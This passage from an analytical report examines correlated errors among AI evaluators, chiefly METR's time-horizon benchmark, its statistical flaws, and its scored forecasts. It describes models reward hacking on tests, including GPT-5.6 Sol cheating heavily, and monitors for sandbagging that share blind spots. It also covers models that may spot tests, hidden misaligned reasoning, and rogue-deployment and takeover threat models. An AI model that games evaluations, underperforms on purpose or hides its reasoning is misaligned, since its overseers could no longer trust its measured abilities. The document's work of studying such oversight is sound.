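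There is a good case for recording each evaluator's estimate before they talk to one another, but no good case for forbidding them to talk. The spread of those first estimates is evidence that can't be collected after they have talked. That spread would not reveal a bias that all of them brought to the question, as with the low median guesses in Zurich.

These experiments also used numerical questions with known answers, and most took minutes. A yes-or-no judgment, such as "this model is safe to release", has no average to move towards. In simple mathematical models of yes-or-no opinions, groups usually settle on the majority's initial view, whether or not it was right.

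### Seventy teams with the same brain scans

Researchers can reach different answers from the same evidence and still share an error, and a large brain imaging experiment found both problems. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 research teams scans of 108 people who had made decisions about risky gambles. Each team had up to 100 days to test the same nine hypotheses, such as whether a certain brain region became more active as the possible winnings grew. The teams used their usual methods, and no two analysed the data in the same way.

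On one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, while on three others only 6% did. On the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's conclusion would have depended on which team's paper appeared. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where an even split would have been 50%.

Much of this variation averaged out. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the teams' underlying brain maps, they found consistent activity for most of the hypotheses. Teams with very similar maps had often reported opposite conclusions because they used different thresholds for what counted as a result. But for two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that ran opposite to most of the others, and four of those seven had made the same kind of modelling mistake without consulting one another.

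The researchers also asked whether people in the field could predict how the analyses would turn out. About six weeks after the teams submitted their results, and before publication, 148 researchers traded in two betting markets, one for members of the 70 teams and one for researchers who had not taken part. They bet on the share of teams that had reported a significant result for each hypothesis. They started with tokens worth $50 and earned money for accuracy.

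| | Average share of teams with a significant result |
|---|---|
| Predicted by team members | 60% |
| Predicted by other researchers | 69% |
| Actual | about 28% |

The actual average is calculated from the shares for individual hypotheses. *The Failure of Blobology*, a commentary on the study, also lists these shares. Both markets' predictions were far too high. The team members had analysed the data themselves, yet they made almost the same error as researchers who had never seen it.

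The team members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96 between their predictions and the results, but their predictions were poorly calibrated. Nine hypotheses are a small sample, and the traders were predicting their colleagues' conclusions, not how the brain works. Still, the researchers shared a mistaken belief about how often their methods produce positive findings, even though they used 70 different ones. That belief may have come from reading mostly published studies, since journals tend to prefer positive results.

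Researchers in other fields have repeated the exercise. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams of social scientists test one hypothesis on one dataset, and again no two teams got the same numbers. Recorded differences in how the teams worked explained less than 2.6% of the variation in their numerical results. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs also explained little, which counts against the idea that analysts simply find what they expect.

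Agreement was higher in *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, which covers 38 analyses of brain activity data measured with light. At least 80% of the groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses about average effects. They tended to agree more on hypotheses that earlier research strongly supported. Those effects may have been the easiest to detect, or some analysts may have accepted expected results quickly and kept adjusting their methods after surprising ones, as physicists may have done with the speed of light. The share of groups that agree doesn't show which explanation is right.

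The brain-imaging study gives an official comparing reports reason to be cautious both when they disagree and when they agree. A single report can depend heavily on choices its readers never see, so a second team's analysis is valuable even when it uses the same data. But both teams may have learned their expectations from the same journals.

### Groupthink and imitation

Another possible source of shared error is groupthink, which the Senate committee blamed for the Iraq estimate. Janis developed the theory in 1972 from case studies of disastrous decisions, such as the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Like the Iraq inquiries, those case studies cannot show how often similar groups decide well.

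Janis's theory of groupthink has not done well in tests. Reviews by Aldag and Fuller (1993) and Esser (1998) found little support for it as a whole. Janis considered cohesion the most important condition, but cohesive groups in the laboratory did not reliably make worse decisions. The evidence was better for a narrower claim, that a leader who announces a preference early makes a group consider fewer alternatives. Few experiments have tested all of Janis's conditions together, so the lack of support leaves the complete theory unproven rather than clearly refuted.

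Groupthink is also not needed to explain most of the errors described here. The students in Zurich sat in cubicles, anonymous to one another, and still converged. The traders in the brain-imaging markets had no harmony to preserve.

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three kinds of pressure that make organisations in the same field similar. An organisation may adopt a practice because a government or funder it depends on demands it. When it does not know what works, it may copy others that seem successful. Its staff may also have the same idea of how to do the job properly as staff at other organisations, because they studied the same subjects, joined the same professional associations and moved between the same employers.

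DiMaggio and Powell argued that organisations can grow alike in these ways without getting better at their work. They expected the most imitation where goals are ambiguous and nobody is sure which methods produce good results. Those conditions also make it hard for an organisation to notice that it has copied a mistake. Evaluators still have a practical reason to imitate, because one that uses the standard method is easier to defend after a failure than one that invented its own.

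The theory predicts that organisations' methods will become similar, which doesn't make those methods wrong. Hospitals that copied one another's hand-washing rules became more alike and also safer. Similarity is also weak evidence of copying, because organisations that face the same problem may find the same solution independently. Finding out whether imitation has spread an error requires comparing the common method with a different one or with the eventual outcome. Comparing methods becomes harder as a field converges, because fewer organisations use a different one.

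## Methods and assumptions that AI evaluators share

The clearest example of an input that AI evaluators share is METR's chart of time horizons, which covers models released since 2019. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad review of AI's capabilities and risks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. An error in the chart could therefore affect many assessments that seem separate. Because METR publishes its method and results, critics have been able to estimate the size of some errors.

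### From human working times to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method for METR. The version METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, not two and a half.) *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacks valid human times for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

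The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and β sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. If h is four hours and β is 0.6, the model should pass about 70% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success would be 24 minutes.

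A four-hour horizon refers to the time tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish these tasks much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across four-hour tasks, so its chance on a particular task may be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people is therefore a useful but far from complete guide to how difficult it will be for a model.

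The human times also depend on who does the task. METR's testers are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee, and professionals who know the code would be faster. A "two-hour task" may therefore take much less time for the people whose work the model might replace.

### How large the known errors are

METR's 95% intervals are wide, and they widened as models improved. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He added that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for the later Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

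The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the models to fail. It needs many such tasks to estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even an enlarged suite had relatively few of them for the latest models. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

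Longer tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR did add much longer tasks in November 2026, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

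METR also made a plain mistake by including a penalty on steep curves in its calculation until March 3, 2026. Statisticians use this technique, called regularisation, to keep estimates stable, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models got horizons that were too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. Alexander Barry explained the error in a METR research note and then tested other parts of the method.

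Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When Barry changed all those failures to successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record. The logistic curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks.

The table gives the estimated effects of several changes to the method. Most of the estimates come from Barry's note. The estimate for removing faulty tasks comes from a November 2025 METR report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the estimate for counting failed human attempts comes from an outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026).

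| Change to the method | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Correct for noise in human times | About 30% lower for the best models, but possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 10% for others |
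| Remove seven faulty tasks | 28% higher for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| Count failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher |

Human times are a noisy measure of task length. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise biases the results because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated, so a model that passes them gets too much credit.

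The errors in the table are not all in the same direction, and nobody knows their net effect. Barry found that reasonable alternatives mostly kept the results inside METR's published intervals. He considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any choice of formula.

Every model takes the same tasks, so the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated. If the long tasks take humans less time than METR thinks, the horizons of all the strongest models are too high. This has little effect on comparisons between models or on the growth rate. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, whereas a systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart is therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model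 has passed 20 hours.

The estimated growth rate could also be wrong. Kwa reports a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks lack measured human completion times, so a consistent error in estimating them could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a similar possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

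Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, question whether equal steps on the chart mean equal progress. They let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming that it rises linearly with the logarithm of that time. They found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although the chart shows both as a tenfold gain. Their method predicted results on held-out tasks better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison, and it moved some models' horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

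Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether AI as a whole is improving "twice as fast". But an evaluator's forecast that a model will reach a certain score on a certain test can still turn out true or false, so we can still check the evaluator's calibration.

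### Software tasks and elicitation

The concentration on software matters because models' abilities differ so much between fields. When METR applied its method to other kinds of work, horizons were fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa also cites an OpenAI test of paid software jobs in which a job's price did not predict whether models succeeded, even though price should roughly track the hours a job takes.

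Other evaluators use different tests, but some concentrate on the same subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that AI companies have deliberately targeted these subjects, partly because a computer can check the answers and reward the model for correct ones. When METR and Epoch AI both report rapid progress, they may therefore agree partly because both test subjects in which models are easiest to train. No comparable evidence shows how far the test suites of Apollo Research or Britain's AI Security Institute overlap with METR's.

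Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get a model to show its full ability. METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. METR's scaffold options include Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. METR adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks before running the real test.

The choice of scaffold can matter more than any error in the curve. Using its own scaffold, METR measured a horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its preliminary estimate with Codex, OpenAI's own product, was under an hour, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. Every evaluator that assumed a model performs best in its developer's product would have underestimated this one by a wide margin. There is little evidence on how similar evaluators' elicitation methods are, so the number that make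 this assumption is unknown.

METR also checked whether the model needed more computing by allowing 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) for each attempt, its highest limit up to then. It found only modest gains beyond 5 million. This is good evidence against an underestimate caused by too few tokens, but it does not show what a better scaffold would have achieved.

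### Assurances that evaluators cannot check

Some facts about a model are visible only to the company that trained it. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR began asking OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased METR's confidence that the results were not misleading.

METR used the checklist again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI gave these assurances, among others:

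- It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities in the model.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned thinking in its written reasoning.
- It had shared any tools or techniques known to improve performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety work inside the company.

METR said that it had assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. They were important to its conclusion. If OpenAI had known of a much better scaffold, for example, the horizon METR measured would have been too low, and its tests might not have revealed this.

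An assurance from OpenAI could be sincere and still wrong, because a company can truthfully say "We know of no contradicting evidence" when it has not looked for any. A second evaluator that asked the company the same question would get the same answer, and a reader might then count one source as two confirmations. American intelligence agencies made this mistake with reports on Iraq.

The Codex-Max evaluation also shows why evaluators ask developers for information. On November 12, 2025, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the model version METR had received five days earlier, and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. Outsiders might not have noticed the bug, so an evaluator that never relied on developers would sometimes be less accurate.

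Similarly, when Barry saw that Claude Opus 4.6 did unusually well on METR's public tasks, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on them. Anthropic said it had not. Five public tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Such checks give an evaluator some evidence for an assurance it would otherwise have to take on trust.

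Wider access lets evaluators observe some things directly instead of relying on assurances, but they still have to interpret what they observe. After its team worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### AI models as judges

Evaluators produce far more text than people can read, so they use AI models to search it. METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for reward hacking (getting a passing mark by cheating). The monitor flagged 27 attempts, and human reviewers confirmed 14, which METR counted as failures. Those 14 were only about 4% of the attempts, but reclassifying them cut the measured time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes.

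People reviewed the flagged attempts, so the main danger was cheating that the monitor did not flag. The same monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models. At that rate, it would have missed about one case here. But the 95% figure covers only cheating that somebody had already recognised, so it excludes any trick that neither people nor monitors recognise.

METR also used a GPT-5 monitor to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. The monitor flagged seven attempts, and people judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, it had caught 79% of artificial examples. Two such monitors would miss only about 4% of cases if their errors were independent (0.21 × 0.21), but 21% if they missed the same cases.

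Research on AI judges suggests that their errors are far from independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes after allowing for their accuracy. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Large, accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them.

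An evaluator therefore gains less than it might expect by adding a second AI judge from another company. METR's case was even less favourable because GPT-5 was judging a closely related model. However, those studies mostly used questions with fixed answers, and the correlation could be higher or lower when judges look for cheating in a long record of work.

Models are also increasingly able to tell tests from real use, which could distort every evaluator's results at once.

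### Staff and funders

The evidence on shared staff is thin. The original time-horizon paper lists an author at Anthropic who did the work at METR, so at least one person has had ties to both an evaluator and a company it assesses. One example does not show how often people move between these organisations or whether they spread mistaken ideas when they do. Such moves can also help evaluators, since someone who has trained models knows where tests go wrong.

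Evidence on whether AI evaluators share funders is lacking. METR refuses money from AI companies, but it and other evaluators may still depend on the same donors. A shared donor would be a reason to look for a shared bias, but would not show that the evaluators had one.

### Whether benchmarks set an upper bound

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max concluded that OpenAI's models posed a very low risk of an AI takeover over the next six months if progress stayed on trend. METR measured the model's time horizon at about 2 hours and 42 minutes, then extrapolated from past progress that OpenAI might reach at most 20 hours within six months. It judged that a model at that level could not speed up AI research tenfold or maintain itself on stolen or purchased computers while evading shutdown.

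The last step requires an assumption about how test scores relate to real-world ability. METR treated benchmark results as rough upper bounds on that ability. Without this assumption, a limit on a model's test score would not imply a limit on the harm it could do.

METR had good reasons for the assumption in 2025. Agents that solved hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic mistakes when running a vending machine or organising a simple party. Earlier that year, METR had found that AI gave experienced open-source programmers little or no gain in productivity, even though the models then had time horizons of about an hour.

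SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents real software problems and checks their code with automated tests. In a March 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR reported that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code from recent agents that passed those tests. If a model passes on 80% of problems and half of that code is unacceptable, it has produced usable work on only 40%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

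*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) claims the largest gap between time horizons based on benchmarks and those based on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the benchmark horizons by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's units, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. Employees may also give models some jobs that nobody could complete. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain all of a 33-fold gap.

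The way models are trained may explain this pattern. Kwa points out that developers can use any task a computer can grade for reinforcement learning. Models therefore get more training on the kinds of tasks found in benchmarks than on work whose quality is hard to judge.

But nearly all of this evidence concerns typical performance, and an upper bound must also hold for the best performance. The merge result compares a model's first submission with what a maintainer would accept. METR notes that better elicitation or human feedback might make agents more useful than that comparison suggests. A programmer who tells the model what is wrong and asks for another version could get acceptable code from an attempt that counted as a failure.

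Someone who wants to do harm may also be able to try repeatedly. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts were independent and failures had no consequences. Neither condition usually holds. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model repeated the same task, 83% of the sets of attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. A model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Repeated attempts still help on tasks where results vary, and benchmarks that report an average success rate do not capture that benefit.

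METR calculated an extreme version of this effect by imagining a composite agent that did as well on each task as whichever tested model did best. The composite had a horizon of about ten hours, several times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR cautions that this figure is inflated by picking lucky results afterwards, and it doubts that anyone could build an agent that did this well with only one attempt at each task.

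Tests can also understate what a model can do. METR found seven faulty or ambiguous tasks, and it counted some passes as failures because the model had used reward hacking. That scoring is right for measuring programming skill, but a model trying to escape control would have no reason to follow the rules, so skill at cheating may be part of the danger. When METR removed the faulty tasks and counted the cheating as success, the horizon rose to about 5 hours and 15 minutes, with an interval of 2 to 17.4 hours. METR still considered that far from concerning.

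The greatest threat to the assumption is a change in how companies train models. Models do worse at real work than on tests partly because messy work is hard to grade, and this gap would shrink if companies found a good way to reward such work. Models could even do better at real work than on tests if they learned mostly from real use while evaluators kept giving them short, isolated tasks. An evaluator that had seen benchmarks exaggerate ability for years might be slow to notice the change.

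The evidence supports METR's assumption for ordinary work by models up to late 2026, but the assumption is a weaker basis for ruling out rare and dangerous successes. One clear case of a model doing something in the real world that it could not do in tests would be stronger evidence against treating test results as an upper bound on ability than many rejected pieces of code are for it.

### Where evaluators and critics disagree

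METR critically examines the arguments of the companies it reviews. In a review published in May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in its argument it had overlooked that AI could speed up research considerably before automating it completely.

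METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own evaluations, and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field, suggested that the model could not do so. Because METR relied on partly different evidence, its agreement is more informative than an endorsement of Anthropic's survey alone would have been. But the absence of public reports is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed such automation and reported it publicly, and a company might well keep it confidential.

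An earlier METR review had a similar outcome. In 2025, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of Anthropic's reasoning might be overconfident. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR replied that this did not cover simple reasoning. The model could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not expose, and this possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the conclusion.

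In both reviews, METR criticised the argument but accepted the verdict. We would expect this if the risks really were low, but also if METR and Anthropic shared an assumption that made the risks look low. The reviews show that METR judged particular pieces of evidence independently, but we cannot tell from them which explanation is correct.

METR's staff also criticise its work. Barry published the note on the mistaken penalty and the other weak points in the calculation, and Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote that many people overstate the precision of its results. At the CIA's weapons centre, by contrast, analysts who pressed for corrections had to leave.

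Much of the outside criticism uses METR's own data. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the same 228 tasks, and ErnestScribbler worked from METR's measurements. Such work can reveal a bad formula or an interval that is too narrow, but it can't show how models would have performed on tasks that METR never included. Naam and Hong used evidence from other kinds of work, and their results differed from the benchmarks far more than any reanalysis did.

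## How AI evaluators' own forecasts have turned out

Flaws in tests do the most damage when they lead to wrong forecasts, because officials use forecasts to decide how urgently to act. METR and its staff have publicly made some forecasts with dates attached, and by December 2026 a few could be compared with events. Those few are a lopsided set, since many come from Ajeya Cotra, who made the earliest ones before joining METR, and four concern the same quantity, the record time horizon.

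| Date | Forecast | Probability | Result by December 5, 2026 | Main doubt about scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | Cotra: scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025 | Medians | Too high on nearly all | A new model raised two records just afterwards |
| Dec 2024 | Cotra: annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI of about $17 billion at the end of 2025 | Median | Too low: about $30.5 billion | The starting figure may have been wrong |
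| Nov 2025 | METR: OpenAI's time horizon no higher than 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, barring trend breaks | 97.5% | Held: about 5.9 hours | Cheating, and models METR did not measure |
| Nov 2025 | METR: OpenAI's agents will speed up AI research more than tenfold within six months | "Unlikely" | Apparently did not happen | Only indirect evidence |
| Late 2025 | METR staff: record time horizon above 16 hours by the end of 2026 | 68% | Happened: 27 hours | METR changed its tasks |
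| Late 2025 | METR staff: record above 32 hours by the end of 2026 | 29% | Open | METR changed its tasks |
| Jan 2026 | Cotra: record of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Median | 27 hours so far | METR changed its tasks |
| Jan 2026 | Cotra: AI research almost fully automated by the end of 2026 | 10% | Open | No company is likely to run the test |
| Mar 2026 | Cotra: true time horizon above 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Best guess | Open | METR may be unable to measure it |
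| May 2026 | METR: robust rogue deployments substantially more plausible "in the coming months" | None given | Unclear | No date or criterion |
| Aug 2026 | Cotra: agents able to set up a lasting, hidden rogue deployment within six months | "Likely" | Open until February 2027 | An ability may exist without anyone seeing it |

### METR's projection for OpenAI

The most exact forecast in the table comes from METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wanted a cautious upper limit on what OpenAI might build in the next six months, so it resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a slightly different time horizon for the model and a slightly different historical growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR extended each trend into the future, assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. Its upper limit was the 97.5th percentile of the results, a time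 horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes in April 2026.

OpenAI's measured models stayed well below that. According to Metavert, which took its figures from METR's data file, GPT-5.2 had a time horizon of about 5.9 hours and GPT-5.4, released in March, about 5.7 hours. The top of GPT-5.2's 95% interval, 13.6 hours, barely reached the limit.

METR was right, but a limit like this should hold 39 times out of 40. Even if METR had been badly overconfident and the true chance of breaking the limit was one in five, the limit would still have held four times out of five, so this one success is only weak evidence that METR's forecasts are well calibrated.

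The projection's success also depends on METR's practice of counting cheating as failure. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article, that GPT-5.4's horizon would be about 13 hours, just under the limit, if cheating counted as success. METR also did not measure every model the projection covered. In May, it listed GPT-5.5 among the models for which it had no time horizon, and the projection was meant to include models that OpenAI used only internally. Metavert reports that METR thought the best internal models at the companies it studied in February and March probably had horizons of 16 hours or more. That judgment was about the companies as a group, so it does not show that OpenAI had passed the limit.

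OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made scoring even harder. On June 26, METR (2026) reported that the model had cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The report came after the April deadline, but the model would have existed by late April if OpenAI had it 60 days before the report.

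METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model when the main test has failed. But it can't help score a forecast that came from the same trend, because the forecast would be checked partly against the trend used to make it.

The result is different for Anthropic's models. METR first reported a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, above the limit, then corrected it in March to 12 hours, below the limit. In April, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached about 17.4 hours, again above it. METR had made no forecast about Anthropic, so this result did not contradict its forecast. But an official who read the projection as a limit on what any company's AI could do by April would have been wrong.

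That reading was riskier than it looked. If METR had set a separate 97.5% limit for each of four companies, each company would have had a 2.5% chance of breaking its limit, but the chance that at least one would do so would have been about 10% if their results were unrelated.

METR also changed its test suite in January 2026, between the forecast and the outcome. It found that the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Converting the old limit to the new scale using GPT-5's change gives about 20.8 hours, and Mythos stays below that. Using Opus 4.5's change gives about 14.9 hours, which Mythos exceeds. OpenAI's measured models stay below the limit under both conversions.

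METR's projection applied only "barring trend breaks." METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing could invalidate it, but did not say how likely that was. If the chance of a trend break was 10%, and half of all breaks would take OpenAI past the limit, the overall chance of passing it would be about 7%, almost three times the 2.5% that a hasty reader would take from the report. If a model had passed the limit, METR could also have called that a trend break, unless it had defined one in advance.

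METR used the projection to support a second forecast, that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold within six months. The available evidence suggests that they did not. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes METR's guess that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration, which means AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Researchers' own speed could have risen by more than that, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power. But a tenfold gain at OpenAI five months earlier seems very unlikely.

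### The staff poll

In late 2025, a METR researcher informally asked colleagues how long a time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. A smooth curve through those two averages implies a median of about 22 hours. Around half of the respondents were technical researchers, and the researcher who ran the survey thought respondents expected slightly faster progress than METR's staff as a whole.

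These forecasts were bold, because the long-run trend of one doubling every seven months would have raised the horizon from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours and 42 minutes to only about ten hours by the end of 2026. The staff correctly expected progress to speed up. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

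The event forecast at 68% happened, so that forecast earns a Brier score of 0.10. The question of whether a model will pass 32 hours is open until December 31. If none does, the 29% forecast will score 0.08, and if one does, it will score 0.50. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would grow from 27 hours to 32 in less than a month, so one strong model measured before the end of the year could pass 32 hours.

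The respondents also saw that the question might become unanswerable because METR was running out of long tasks, and they gave only about a 60% chance that the result would be unambiguous. METR produced new tasks, but the new figures may not be on the same scale as the old ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.9 hours in November 2025. Doubling every 3.6 months would have produced about 49 hours a year later, not 27. Progress may have been uneven, but the new tasks probably also give shorter horizons than the old ones. On the old scale, the record might already be past 32 hours.

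### Cotra's forecasts

Cotra has published more scoreable forecasts than anyone else connected with METR, and has since scored them. The oldest set dates from December 13, 2024, when Cotra answered the AI Digest survey of predictions for 2025. In a retrospective on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra found that the forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record roughly a week after the forecast.

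The revenue forecast was far too low. Cotra expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion. A friend of Cotra's who looked into it thought the survey's starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion instead of $4.5 billion. Applying Cotra's growth multiple to the higher figure gives about $24 billion, which is much closer but still too low.

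In January 2026, Cotra forecast a record time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went a little higher because progress might have sped up.

By March, Cotra considered this forecast "much too conservative". Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that METR had 19 software tasks it thought would take people more than eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. With ten months of the year left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that models would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours, if METR could measure it.

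So far, Cotra's earlier forecast has been more accurate than her revised one. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the earlier 24 and far from the revised 100. This comparison may be unfair to the revised forecast, which was about tasks like those in the old suite. If the old suite would now give about 49 hours, both forecasts were off by roughly a factor of two, the earlier one too low and the revised one too high.

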